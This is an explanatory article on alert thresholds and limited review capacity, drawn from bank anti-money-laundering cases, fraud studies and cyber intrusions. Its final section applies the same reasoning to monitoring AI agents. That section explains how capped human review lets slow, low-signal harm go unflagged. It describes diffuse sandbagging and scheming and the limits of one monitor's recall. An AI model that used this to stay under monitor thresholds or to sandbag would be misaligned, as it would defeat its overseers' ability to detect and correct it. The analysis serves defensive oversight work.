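The Kaplan–Meier method can't correct for the omission, because no one has a list of intrusions still in progress. It worked for Sigma because the researchers had a complete list of exclusions, including those still in force. Mandiant's cases also come only from organisations that discovered something and hired the company, and a small firm with a minor theft may do neither.

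Even for known intrusions, the start date can be hard to establish. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, and Kutscher (2026) warns in *M-Trends 2026* that they then cannot tell how an intruder who arrived nearly 400 days earlier got in. Investigators who can date an intrusion only from the earliest surviving evidence may record a dwell time that is far too short.

Mandiant advises security teams to treat minor malware alerts as urgent, because criminals who gain a foothold now often pass it to a second group almost at once. The median time before this handoff fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Following this advice would help against fast attacks but use more of the false-alarm budget. A team with nearly 14,000 alerts a day would have to choose which minor alerts to treat as urgent, and would probably put faint signs of a slow intruder last.

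Lower thresholds would not have prevented all of the long intrusions in Mandiant's data. Many spies targeted routers and other network devices that can't run the usual monitoring software. If a device produces no records for a monitor to score, its activity goes undetected at any threshold, so the remedy is to collect more data.

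## A bank that matched its alerts to its staff

Few organisations reveal how much their monitors miss. U.S. Bank, then the fifth-largest bank in the United States, had to disclose this in 2018, when it settled charges that it had limited its money-laundering alerts to the number its staff could handle. The settlement papers describe the limits, the bank's own tests of activity just below them, and a later search for suspicious activity the bank had missed because of them.

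### How banks look for money laundering

Under the Bank Secrecy Act, American banks must watch for customers who are moving or disguising the proceeds of crime. When a bank has reason to suspect this, it must send a *suspicious activity report* to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. This applies to transactions that total at least $5,000 and appear to involve illegal money, to evade the Act's rules, or to have no lawful purpose. The bank normally has 30 days to file and doesn't have to prove a crime. Police and prosecutors use the reports to open investigations, find accomplices and trace money.

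Software scores or filters transactions and raises alerts, and an investigator decides whether each alert warrants a report. From 2004 to 2014, U.S. Bank used a commercial system called SearchSpace, which the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2018) describes. One of its tools, Security Blanket, scored account activity by how unusual it was for the customer. Each month it added up the scores and raised alerts on the accounts or customers with the highest totals. The other tool, Queries, was a set of 22 rules for detecting particular signs of laundering.

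Adding up a month of scores combines several faint signs, much as CuSum does. But a score for unusual behaviour is poor at catching a customer who launders a steady amount from the day the account opens, because laundering is that customer's usual behaviour.

### Five hundred alerts a month

On the software vendor's advice, the bank set Security Blanket to produce a fixed number of alerts a month, instead of alerting on every account above a chosen level of risk. The cap was 1,500 in 2004, and managers had cut it to 500 by 2009, even though the bank was growing. An account with a high score could go unreviewed because 500 others scored higher.

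According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, the bank usually justified the cuts in internal memoranda as a way to free investigators for Queries, which were more likely to find suspicious activity. That would have been reasonable if the bank had reviewed everything the Queries found, but it also capped alerts from the six Queries that produced the most. For several wire-transfer Queries, staff chose which alerts to investigate after the software had raised them. The wire report for June 2013 listed more than 57,000 customers, some possibly more than once, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100.

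The bank had 25 to 30 investigators for much of this period and 32 in 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion. As early as 2005, the bank noted in an internal document that staffing increasingly determined the limits, and called this a risk. In December 2009, the officer in charge of the anti-money-laundering programme warned the chief compliance officer that reports would be 47% higher that year than in 2007 and inquiries from law enforcement would be 123% higher, while staff would be only 15.6% higher. He got no answer and wrote again in April. Several months later, the bank hired two investigators.

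The limits also kept the bank from using strong evidence from other sources. In July 2010, staff proposed a database that would raise an alert when the bank received a subpoena or other legal demand about a customer. They expected it to produce 340 alerts a month. The officer replied that this was "not practical to take on UNTIL the staff is there to work them", and the bank shelved the plan.

An officer who joined in July 2012 ordered an end to the Security Blanket cap. The following February, the bank replaced it with a fixed score threshold chosen to produce about the same number of alerts. That number was still based on staffing rather than on any judgement about which scores were dangerous. Under the new threshold, monthly totals ranged from 380 to 610.

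Another rule stopped Queries from raising a new alert on an account within 90 days of the last one. It applied however suspicious the account's later activity was, and whether or not the earlier alert had led to a report.

Such a rule saves investigators from reviewing the same activity twice, but it works poorly for slow threats. The first alert on a patient launderer is likely to look innocent, and the case becomes convincing only as alerts accumulate. An investigator who dismissed the first alert would get no more from Queries on that account for three months. Security Blanket could still flag the account, but only if it ranked among the top 500.

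In 2014, a consultant examined three of the Queries and estimated that the 90-day rule had suppressed as many as 6,000 "productive" alerts in 2013. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) puts the number at about 6,888. Several alerts could concern one account, and the bank may already have reported some of the customers, so it probably missed far fewer launderers than alerts.

### What the bank found below its limits

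From at least 2007, the bank ran below-threshold tests on several Queries. Staff sampled cases that had just missed the threshold, and investigators reviewed them as if they were ordinary alerts. By October 2009, they had reviewed 47 cases within 10% of the threshold and filed reports on 17. In his memo that December, the officer gave the rate as 26%, but 17 out of 47 is 36%. He added that a regulator "could very easily argue" that the bank should be reviewing more.

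Later results were worse. In November 2011, the employee who ran the tests wrote that report rates over the past year had averaged between 30% and 80% for the four Queries tested. FinCEN gives the average as 50%.

These rates are far too high for a sensible threshold. Stopping where 30% of the next cases deserve a report makes sense only if missing a report is at most 2.3 times as bad as a needless review. At 80%, a needless review would have to be at least four times as bad as a missed report.

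Members of the committee that set the thresholds wanted to lower them but had nobody to review the extra alerts. Instead, the bank stopped testing in April 2012. According to the committee's minutes, the reason was that most of the customers found through testing would eventually cross the threshold and be reviewed anyway. The analysis behind this claim used a small sample, and fewer than half of the customers in it ever crossed. The bank's parent company later admitted that this explanation was a pretext and that the bank stopped mainly because the report rates were high and it lacked the resources to address them.

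The excuse would have been weak even with better numbers, because it did not account for how much money customers could move before they crossed the threshold. It also depended on customers' scores rising on their own, which a launderer aiming to stay below the threshold would try to prevent.

### What later reviews found

The bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), began asking about alert limits in early 2014, after a new examiner who had once worked at the bank found evidence of them. The bank then hired the consultant, who examined accounts that had fallen below the limits. After a 2015 order from the OCC, the bank also carried out a *look-back*, searching old transactions again with the limits removed and other gaps closed.

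| Review | Cases or alerts | Outcome | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's test, to October 2009 | 47 | 17 reports | 36% |
| Consultant's sample from Queries, 2013 | 68 | 26 "productive or potentially productive" | 38% |
| Consultant's sample from Security Blanket | 97 | 21 "productive or potentially productive" | 22% |
| Consultant's estimate for a Security Blanket cap of 1,000, April 2006 to December 2008 | At most 16,500 | 561 reports | At least 3.4% |
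| Whole look-back | 24,179 | 2,121 reports | 9% |

"Productive or potentially productive" means the consultant could find no reasonable explanation for the activity, which is a looser test than filing a report. The samples are also small, so their percentages have wide margins of error.

The fourth row is the best evidence for the bank's original reasoning. Doubling the cap from 500 to 1,000 would have added at most 500 alerts in each of 33 months. The consultant estimated that this would have produced 561 more reports, which could mean up to 29 extra reviews per report. Investigators would have found more by working through the capped Queries first. The yield probably falls as a team reviews cases further below the limit, so the 30% to 80% yield found just under it can't be applied to all the cases below it.

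The late reports from the look-back covered transactions worth $719,465,772. The caps caused only some of these late reports. The complaint's breakdown accounts for 1,554 of the 2,121 reports, so the table uses FinCEN's breakdown, whose figures add up to the total.

| Part of the look-back | Period | Late reports | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert caps | Six-month periods between July 2012 and June 2014 | 987 | Over $220 million |
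| Separate review of Queries | September 2015 to February 2016 | 541 | Over $90 million |
| High-risk customers and cash services | May 2014 to April 2015 | 162 | Over $380 million |
| Western Union transfers | January to June 2014 | 431 | Over $12 million |

The caps therefore account for 47% of the reports but less than a third of the money. Even the 987 reports include some that the bank found by widening what its Queries covered. FinCEN also gives a larger figure for "alert suppression", 1,528 reports worth more than $318 million. That figure matches the first two rows combined, but the second row covers a period after the bank had lifted its caps.

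The other two rows describe failures that a lower threshold would not have fixed. The bank's customer risk ratings left out facts such as occupation and country of citizenship. Its software also never received the Western Union transfers that people without accounts made at its branches, so those transfers had no score. In 2012 they made up about half of 1.1 million transfers.

On the other hand, the look-back covered only six months for each failure, while the caps lasted at least five years. At the same rate, five years of caps would have left nearly 10,000 reports unfiled. This figure is rough because the caps and the bank's size both changed. The share of reports the bank missed is also unknown, since the published documents don't give the number it filed on time.

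### What the bank admitted and what it paid

The bank and its parent, U.S. Bancorp, admitted most of the facts alleged in the complaint. The parent agreed that the statement of facts was true, including the cuts to the cap, the staffing, the test results and the reason for ending the tests. The bank also accepted that statement in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Stipulation and Order of Settlement and Dismissal* (2018), along with the 987 reports, both of the consultant's samples and the estimate of 6,000 alerts for the 90-day rule. FinCEN's average of 50%, its count of 6,888 alerts and its figures of 541 and 162 reports are the agency's own findings and are not among the admissions.

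The admissions also cover concealment. OCC staff had repeatedly warned bank officials against basing the bank's monitoring on the size of its staff. The bank gave the OCC some monthly alert targets and test results in 2008 and 2010, but its officials did not disclose that resources determined the limits, even when examiners asked how they managed alerts. In 2013, the official who had long overseen the programme removed references to alert caps from a presentation for the chief executive.

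The U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* describes two felony charges, which prosecutors agreed to drop after two years if the company kept to the agreement. The Federal Reserve (2018) lists a $528 million forfeiture to the Justice Department and penalties of $75 million from the OCC and $185 million from FinCEN. These amounts overlap because FinCEN accepted $70 million for its penalty once the parent had paid its share to the Justice Department. *FinCEN Imposes Its First Penalty on a Bank Compliance Officer*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, puts the combined total at $613 million, including a Federal Reserve penalty.

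The bank paid that sum for more than the caps, because the criminal case also covered its failure to report Scott Tucker, a customer whose illegal payday-lending business had more than $2 billion in revenue between 2008 and 2012. Most of that money passed through his accounts at the bank. The caps didn't cause this failure. In April 2011, SearchSpace raised an alert on an account linked to Tucker's brother, but a branch employee hesitated to question such a valuable customer, and an analyst closed the alert without filing a report.

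In March 2020, FinCEN also fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 for failing to prevent the violations. It was the agency's first fine against a bank compliance officer for such a failure. FinCEN found that two subordinates had warned him that the caps made the system inadequate.

By the time of the settlement, the bank had spent more than $200 million on improvements. It had 228 people whose duties included investigating alerts, about seven times as many as in 2012.

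### TD Bank and the cost of monitoring

At TD Bank, the tenth-largest in the United States, cost limits affected which transactions the software examined. The bank signed a plea agreement in October 2024 and admitted the facts in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*. Its executives enforced a "flat cost paradigm", meant to keep each department's budget the same from year to year. The bank spent less on its American anti-money-laundering programme in 2021 than in 2018, while its profits rose by about 26%.

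From January 2018 to April 2024, the bank's automated system did not monitor 92% of transactions by number and 74% by value, or about $18.3 trillion. These included most cheques and all domestic transfers through the main American clearing system for electronic payments. Staff repeatedly proposed rules to cover these gaps, and managers rejected them.

Some transactions that the system did examine could hardly have set off an alert. In 2020, the bank added payments made through Zelle, a mobile app, to two rules designed for wire transfers. The rules flagged personal accounts that received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days. But the bank limited personal Zelle activity to $10,000 in any 30 days. A customer who sent $300 every day would use 90% of the monthly allowance but send only $1,500 in five days, a sixth of the alert threshold.

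Senior staff at TD Bank knew of the U.S. Bank settlement. One told an oversight committee that TD reviewed cases below each threshold and lowered the threshold if enough of them warranted reports. But TD had effectively stopped this testing by the start of 2018. Over the next five years, it tested the thresholds of only one of its roughly 40 rules.

A bank that spends less on maintaining its monitor can also waste the reviews it pays for. In 2019, a consultant found that outdated settings were producing so many alerts that staff had trouble concentrating on high-risk customers. Retuning the rules might have helped the same number of investigators catch more, but managers postponed such work to save money.

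Three laundering networks moved at least $671 million through the bank, mostly in obvious ways. Da Ying Sze, who led the largest, sometimes deposited more than $1 million in cash in a day. Around 2011, the bank had switched off several rules for large cash transactions by businesses. It intended to retune them but did not restore them until late 2022. The TD Bank case therefore shows that budget pressure can make a monitor miss obvious crime, but it is little evidence of how well a properly maintained monitor would catch a patient launderer. Below-threshold testing could not have revealed the largest gap, because it checks transactions that fall just below an alert threshold, and the software never examined the transactions in that gap at all.

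ABA Banking Journal (2024) reports that TD Bank agreed to pay $3.1 billion to settle with four agencies, about five times as much as U.S. Bank.

### The dispute over what the reports are worth

Banks complain that they spend heavily on reviews that find nothing, and the look-back partly supports that complaint. Even though it targeted known gaps, it produced about 11 alerts for every report. At an hour per alert, the 24,179 alerts would have taken roughly 13 investigators a year to review.

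The $719 million is the value of the transactions in the late reports, not the amount laundered, because a report isn't proof of a crime. FinCEN stated that some of the reports described troubling potential crimes, and the bank admitted that they included suspected *structuring*, in which people split deposits to stay under a reporting limit. But neither the complaint nor FinCEN's assessment gives the number of reports that led to an investigation, a charge or a conviction, so the harm from the caps is uncertain, even though the number of missing reports is fairly well documented.

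U.S. Bank's own figures suggest that investigators wanted its information. In 2009, law-enforcement inquiries to the bank were growing more than twice as fast as its reports. But the inquiries don't show how often a report was useful, because investigators can approach a bank for many other reasons.

The number of reports is also a poor measure of success. TD Bank filed more than 500 reports on large cash transactions by Sze, worth over $400 million in total, without identifying him as the person behind them. It filed a suspicious activity report on another of the three networks only after law enforcement alerted it, when that network had already moved nearly $120 million.

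Penalties give banks a reason to report too much. When a bank willfully fails to file a report, the law allows a civil penalty of $25,000 or the amount of the transaction up to $100,000, whichever is greater. Suppose a review costs $100 and a bank expects to pay $25,000 for every report it misses. It should then review anything with more than a 0.4% chance of deserving a report, and file whenever it is in doubt. A bank that never expects to pay a penalty has little financial reason to review anything. Neither incentive depends on whether investigators will use the report.

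The US government has moved toward the banks' view. In April 2025, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised to seek changes that would focus the rules on national security and higher-risk areas, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*. A year later, FinCEN (2026) proposed a rule that would judge banks' programmes by how well they combat illicit finance instead of by "mere technical compliance". Once a bank had properly established a programme, its regulators could take certain actions only over the most serious failures in carrying it out, and would have to consult FinCEN first.

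The new limit on enforcement could have protected a bank like U.S. Bank only if regulators treated an alert cap as a failure to carry out a sound programme, rather than as a flaw in the programme's design. They would then have had to show that the failure was among the most serious. The distinction is hard to draw when a bank writes good rules and then hires too few people to apply them. TD Bank's programme, for example, had elements that looked adequate on paper.

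In late October, when the rule was still a proposal, *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) described a debate over whether the rule would make supervision smarter or weaker. On 17 November, FinCEN also proposed changing the checks that banks make on their customers. The FDIC (2026), which insures bank deposits and supervises some banks, welcomed this proposal, saying it would let banks concentrate on the greatest threats. The public will have 60 days to comment after the proposal appears in the Federal Register.

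## Cases of slow fraud and long intrusions

According to the damage formula, a thief who slows down should go uncaught for longer and, down to a certain pace, steal more in total. Real cases are the obvious check on this, but like dwell times, they leave out offenders nobody has found, and often those prosecutors chose not to pursue.

Case reports also seldom mention what monitor the victim was running, where its threshold was set, or whether someone dismissed an alert. That makes it hard to tell whether the crime went unnoticed because the false-alarm budget was tight or because nobody was looking for it.

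### Insider fraud at American financial firms

The most direct support for the prediction comes from *Insider Threat Study* (Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues, 2012), which concluded that criminals who took a "low and slow" approach did more damage and escaped detection for longer. The study came from CERT, a computer-security programme at Carnegie Mellon University, and used US Secret Service files on 80 frauds since 2005, most of them against banks and other financial firms. Insiders committed 67 of the frauds, and all but one of those cases ended in a conviction.

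For 47 of the insider cases, the files contained enough dates to reconstruct what happened. On average, the fraud began more than five years after the employer hired the offender and lasted almost 32 months before anyone detected it. Frauds that lasted less than 32 months cost an average of $382,750, while longer ones cost $479,000, or 25% more.

The claim that slow offenders escaped detection for longer is true by definition, because the comparison sorted cases by how long they lasted, not by the offender's pace. However, Cummings and colleagues do report that offenders in the long cases stole much less per month. Those cases averaged 132 separate thefts, or 58 without one offender who stole 756 times in 47 months. The two averages imply that the number of thefts was known for only about ten of the long cases.

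The claim about damage is based on the 25% difference, and Cummings and colleagues acknowledge that their data show no definitive correlation. One of the 80 frauds cost $28 million, but it can't be in either group because it would have pushed that group's average above $1 million. Including it could have made the difference much larger or reversed it.

The choice of cases may also have made slow offenders seem to go undetected for longer than they usually do. Prosecutors often pass over small losses. If they ignored any fraud below $100,000, an employee who stole $2,000 a month would appear in the files only after stealing for more than four years. The files would leave out employees who stole at the same rate but were caught within a year.

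The study's figures for employees below management level give a more mixed picture:

| Type of job | Offenders | Average duration | Average loss | Loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting | 6 | 41 months | $472,096 | $11,627 |
| Customer service | 14 | 10 months | $191,338 | $18,350 |
| Technical | 4 | 26 months | $104,430 | $4,041 |
| Analysis | 3 | 20 months | $54,785 | $2,785 |

Customer-service staff stole fastest and lasted the shortest time, as the theory predicts. But the analysts stole slowest and did the least harm, and the accountants lasted longest while stealing almost three times as fast as the technical staff. Cummings and colleagues note that accountants were often the only safeguard for proper accounting, so few other people could notice. The groups are far too small to settle the question, but the results suggest that access and supervision matter at least as much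 as pace.

An accountant had sole charge of the books at her supervisor's staffing agency. She invented an employee and collected that person's wages for six years, taking a little over $100,000, or about $1,400 a month. The supervisor discovered the theft while preparing to buy a house. In another case, a bank branch manager passed on the account details of 25 customers over three months, and accomplices withdrew $228,000. The accountant's fraud lasted about 24 times as long but took less than half as much.

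A false-alarm budget probably doesn't explain most of these frauds. Audits uncovered 41% of them, and software is known to have helped detect only 6%. CERT told Congress in 2011 that automated detection is difficult because malicious insiders typically do the same things online as they do every day. That would make false alarms a problem for any monitor, but the study doesn't report how many of the victims had a monitor. A simpler explanation for the staffing agency's loss is that nobody checked the accountant's work.

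Cummings and colleagues suggest looking for places where an insider could stay below a limit, such as $10,000 for transactions made without a manager's approval. They don't say how many of the offenders stayed below such a limit.

### Why longer frauds cost more

A larger and newer collection shows a much stronger link between duration and loss. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 frauds by people against their own employers. ACFE members investigated these cases in 143 countries and territories between January 2024 and September 2025. The median duration was 12 months, and the median loss was $104,000.

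The last column of the table divides each median loss by the midpoint of its range of durations, which gives a rough monthly pace.

| Duration | Share of cases | Median loss | Approximate loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months or less | 33% | $40,000 | $11,000 |
| 7–12 months | 23% | $100,000 | $11,000 |
| 13–18 months | 9% | $150,000 | $10,000 |
| 19–24 months | 13% | $168,000 | $8,000 |
| 25–36 months | 9% | $250,000 | $8,000 |
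| 37–48 months | 4% | $429,000 | $10,000 |
| 49–60 months | 4% | $800,000 | $15,000 |
| More than 60 months | 5% | $1,115,000 | No midpoint |

Longer frauds will usually cost more even if nobody tries to evade detection, because the total loss is the monthly loss multiplied by the number of months. Their larger losses therefore don't by themselves show that thieves gain by being patient. Suppose 1,000 employees each steal $9,000 a month, and random audits catch one in 12 of the remaining thieves every month. The average thief lasts a year, but by luck alone about 15 of them last more than four years and take more than $430,000 each.

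If offenders lasted longer because they stole more slowly, the monthly loss would fall as duration rose. Against a well-tuned CuSum, halving the pace roughly quadruples the delay, so a thief who slows down enough to last 16 times as long takes only about four times as much. In the ACFE data, frauds in the 49–60 month range lasted about 16 times as long as those in the shortest range and cost 20 times as much, so the typical long fraud was no slower than the typical short one.

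The offender's position probably explains part of this pattern. Frauds by owners and executives lasted a median of 23 months and took about $20,700 a month, compared with eight months and $6,300 for those by ordinary employees. People at the top can steal faster and for longer because they have more authority and fewer people checking them. This difference could hide a benefit of stealing slowly among people in the same job.

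Expense fraud is closer to a slow threat. Employers lost only about $1,900 a month to it, and it lasted a median of 18 months, six months longer than the typical fraud. But the median loss was only about $36,000, roughly a third of the overall median. Theft through false refunds or cancelled sales at a cash register was slower still, at $1,200 a month. It lasted the usual 12 months and cost $14,000. Employees who padded their expense claims may not have chosen to steal slowly, since such claims offer few chances to take a large sum.

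Neither collection allows a fair test, which would compare people with the same access and controls who stole at different rates, including those who were never caught. ACFE also acknowledges that its cases don't represent all occupational fraud.

As in the CERT study, people found most of the frauds. Tips led to 43% of the discoveries, internal audits to 15% and management reviews to 13%. No other method, including automated monitoring, accounted for more than 5%. ACFE attributes more than half of the frauds to missing or overridden controls, so those employers needed better controls more than a lower alert threshold.

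### Small charges on more than a million cards

A thief can also spread harm over many victims instead of over time. In March 2010, the US Federal Trade Commission asked a court to stop a scheme that had done this since at least 2006. According to the *Federal Trade Commission's Memorandum in Support of Its Ex Parte Motion* (2010), the scheme had put more than $10 million in unauthorised charges on more than 1.3 million credit and debit cards. The charges ranged from 20 cents to $10, and most cards received only one.

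Few cardholders disputed the charges. ITBusiness.ca's *Millions plundered from unsuspecting consumers in online credit card fraud* gives slightly different totals, $9.5 million and 1.35 million cards, or about $7 a card. It reports that victims noticed only 78,724 of the charges and left about 94% uncontested. In *Stealing $10 Million, 20 cents at a time*, garwarner (2010), a university specialist in computer forensics, puts the undisputed share at 90%.

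Many victims probably never noticed the charge. Those who noticed it saw a plausible company name and a toll-free number on their statement. When they called, the number was disconnected or a recording asked them to leave a message, and nobody called back. The FTC thinks most then gave up because the amount was so small.

Card companies had a similar reason to ignore the charges. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told the reporter that most fraud-detection systems wouldn't detect anything under $10. If reviewing a $7 charge costs $5, the review is worthwhile only when the charge is at least 71% likely to be fraudulent, and hardly any small charge looks that suspicious on its own.

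The cost of false alarms explains why a monitor did not flag each harmful event better in this case than in the others. But that explanation depends on Litan's general statement and on the FTC's view that the thieves kept charges small to avoid detection. Neither source documents the threshold any particular bank used.

A CuSum for each card wouldn't have helped, because a single charge gives it nothing to add up. The evidence was much stronger at the merchant level. The FTC found 116 fake merchant accounts, averaging about 11,600 charges and 680 disputes each. If customers of honest merchants disputed 1% of their charges, an honest merchant of that size would get, on average, about 116 disputes, with a standard deviation of about 11. Even one fake account would stand out, but disputes arrive some time after the charges, when much of the money may be gone.

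The fraud also depended on weak checks when merchants signed up. One payment processor, First Data, had accepted 110 of the 116 accounts. The thieves had given their companies names similar to those of real businesses, used those businesses' tax numbers, and rented office addresses nearby. They ran credit checks on victims of identity theft before listing them as the owners.

More than 1,000 consumers also complained to the FTC. In January 2009, more than a year before the FTC went to court, the Boston Globe reported on mysterious 25-cent charges from one of the fake companies. A dollar threshold can explain why nobody reviewed a given charge, but the poor merchant checks and the slow response to complaints better explain how the scheme lasted four years.

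The court froze the defendants' assets, but the FTC hadn't identified the organisers. The FTC noted when it announced the case that a complaint is not a finding that anyone broke the law.

### Cash deposits just below $10,000

The card thieves had to guess which charges were too small to attract attention, but people who deposit cash at an American bank can look up the reporting limit. Under the Bank Secrecy Act, a bank must report any cash transaction of more than $10,000 to FinCEN. If it knows that several transactions on the same business day are by or for one person, it must add them together. Splitting a sum to avoid the report is a federal crime called structuring, even if the money was honestly earned.

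Someone with $90,000 in cash could deposit $9,000 on each of ten days without exceeding the limit. But ten deposits of exactly that size are suspicious, so banks need a second monitor that looks for patterns below the limit. A more patient person could deposit about $2,000 a week for 45 weeks, which would look much more like a small shop's takings.

The law sets the $10,000 limit, so a bank can't raise it when staff are busy, but the false-alarm budget does affect the search for structuring. A restaurant may innocently deposit $8,000 or $9,000 every few days, and an investigator has to learn about the business before dismissing the alert. A bank with too few investigators will have to ignore the less obvious patterns. The late reports that U.S. Bank filed after its look-back included suspected structuring, but the published figures don't show how much of it the alert caps had hidden.

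Publishing the limit makes it easy to avoid. The structuring law partly makes up for this by letting prosecutors charge someone for avoiding the limit, without having to prove where the money came from.

### Volt Typhoon

In February 2024, security agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom warned that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese state, had broken into the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations. The warning, published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) as *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, reports signs that the group had kept access to some networks for at least five years. The American agencies believe the group wanted to be able to disrupt essential services during a crisis or war,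 rather than to gather intelligence.

The intruders mostly used valid accounts and the administrative tools already on their victims' computers, a practice known as *living off the land*. After gaining access to an account, they did little except learn about the network and renew their stolen passwords. In one network, they probably copied the password database from three servers over four years. The agencies also think the intruders sometimes avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours so as not to set off alerts.

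This long intrusion only partly fits the definition of a slow threat. A single copy of the password database could give the intruders control of most accounts, so the danger didn't build up through many small thefts. A monitor had to recognise a few serious actions that looked like routine administration. Adding up faint evidence would have helped less here than against the employee who copies records every day, because on most days there may have been no evidence to add.

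The five-year figure is a minimum, and it applies to some of the known victims. CISA doesn't give a typical duration or say how often defenders caught the group early. The case shows that quiet intruders can stay for years, but not how much longer they stay than noisy ones.

The agencies' companion guide, CISA's *Joint Guidance Identifying and Mitigating LOTL* (2024), reports that CISA's red teams often used ordinary administrative tools in their test attacks and that defenders rarely detected them. Some organisations had not tuned their detection software and had more alerts than they could manage. Vulnerability scanners and automatic maintenance added false alarms because they often perform powerful actions that look suspicious.

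These observations come from tests, not from Volt Typhoon's victims. Neither document describes a victim whose analysts dismissed an alert about the group or set their threshold too high to receive one.

The agencies give several other reasons why such activity goes unnoticed:

- Default settings often don't record enough detail to distinguish an intruder from an administrator, and some suppliers charge extra for better logs.
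- Routers and similar devices rarely have advanced logging, and Volt Typhoon commonly entered through devices of this kind.
- Many organisations have no baseline of normal activity, so their analysts can't tell what is unusual.
- Some victims were small organisations with limited security.
- Volt Typhoon selectively deleted logs.

Missing records and weak monitoring therefore explain the five years better than a tight false-alarm budget does. The budget may still have contributed through exclusions. The red teams found that PsExec, a tool that runs commands on other computers, had overly broad exceptions because administrators used it regularly. Like Sigma's exclusions, these could hide an intruder who uses the same tool.

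The agencies recommend keeping detailed logs in a central place where intruders can't alter them, building baselines, and reducing noisy alerts. A team that adds logs without improving its baselines may have to raise its alert threshold to stay within its false-alarm budget.

Volt Typhoon remained active after the warning. In October 2026, *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on new research that traced a three-year operation against government, defence and critical-infrastructure networks. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reported that the group had entered hundreds of critical-infrastructure networks through a rapidly changing set of hacked devices. Changing devices often would weaken any detector that keeps a separate running total for each outside address, because the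 intruder could move to a new address before the total reached the alert limit.

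## Monitoring AI systems with limited human review

AI companies use their own models as *agents*, which write code, run experiments and operate computers for hours with little supervision. An agent can do damage through carelessness, or because training gave it aims its developer didn't intend, a problem called *misalignment*. Companies don't have enough staff to review everything their agents do, so they monitor the agents much as banks monitor payments.

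### How AI control protocols use human review

*AI control* is research on how to use a model safely even if it might be trying to cause harm. In a typical protocol, a monitor scores how suspicious each of the model's actions is, and the protocol blocks the highest-scoring actions or sends them to a person, up to a fixed share of the total. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the monitor is typically another advanced AI model, which reads the first model's actions and the reasoning it writes out while planning them.

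Reviewing a fixed share of sessions has the same effect as capping alerts. Suppose a company runs 200,000 agent sessions a day and reviews the seven with the highest scores. If harmless scores follow a bell curve, the review threshold is 3.98 standard deviations above their mean. A harmful session has about an even chance of reaching a reviewer if its expected score is four standard deviations above that mean, but only about one chance in 700 if it is one standard deviation above.

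Suppose the model does slightly harmful work in 1% of its sessions, with a shift of one each time. That makes 2,000 harmful sessions a day. About three of them reach a reviewer, mixed in with seven false alarms, and all three look like ordinary poor work.

The company has an advantage over an employer with thousands of staff because its agents may all be copies of one model. If so, it can treat the 200,000 sessions as evidence about that one model. In the example, the average score rises by only 0.01 standard deviations, but the average over that many independent sessions would normally vary by about 0.002, so the rise would stand out within a day.

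That calculation requires a stable baseline, which a new model doesn't have. Its average score will differ from its predecessor's for many innocent reasons, and staff keep giving it new tasks and tools. The company also has no copy of the new model that it knows to be honest and could use for comparison.

Developers take the possibility of slow harm seriously. In an April 2026 risk update on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic considers a model that takes many small misaligned actions that add up to a catastrophe, or small actions that make a larger one possible later. An earlier Anthropic report on its model Claude Opus 4.6 lists eight routes to catastrophe, and the first is "diffuse sandbagging" on safety research. A model sandbags when it deliberately does worse than it can, and diffuse sandbagging is spread thinly over many tasks.

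### Seven alerts a day at OpenAI

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitored the coding agents its staff use. IT Brief UK reported that the monitor had covered tens of millions of sessions in five months. About 1,000 of them triggered moderate-severity alerts, which went to safety and security staff. None triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming.

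A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day. If each took an hour to review, that would occupy one person. Many of the alerts came from staff testing the monitor, so the number of real cases was smaller. If the total was 30 million sessions, about one in 30,000 set off an alert.

Seven alerts a day is a light load for a company of OpenAI's size, and the published figures don't show that OpenAI chose the threshold to suit its staffing. Perhaps there were few alerts because few sessions looked bad. If staffing wasn't the constraint, OpenAI could have lowered the threshold until it got 70 alerts a day. In the bell-curve example, that would raise the chance of catching a session with a shift of three from 16% to 35%.

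The absence of top-level alerts is reassuring only to the extent that the monitor can detect scheming. If it catches every scheming session, then no alerts means no such sessions took place, but if it catches only one in a hundred, there would still be a 5% chance of no alerts after 300 of them.

OpenAI's main evidence about recall is that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, along with others they had not reported. The research centre's network alerts did worse, missing attacks that users noticed. OpenAI's result shows that its monitor had no obvious gap in the kinds of misbehaviour people see for themselves, but the strength of this evidence depends on the number of reports. If employees made ten, flagging all ten would still be compatible with a recall as low as 74% for that kind of case.

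The larger difficulty is that employees and the monitor may notice the same incidents. Suppose there are 100 incidents, 20 of them conspicuous and 80 subtle. The monitor flags all of the conspicuous ones and eight of the subtle ones, so its recall is 28%. Employees report ten conspicuous incidents and no subtle ones. Because the monitor flagged all ten, its recall measured against employee reports would be 100%. A slow threat would be among the subtle incidents, because an employee who sees only one session has no reason to report it.

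OpenAI has since built a more elaborate system, described in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026). It has four automated layers before the human response. The first consists of *activation probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal state. The next three are a model that reviews the agent's work, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. OpenAI also tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current traffic. These tests and audits are much stronger checks on recall than a comparison with employee reports.

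### From a million exchanges to thirty summaries

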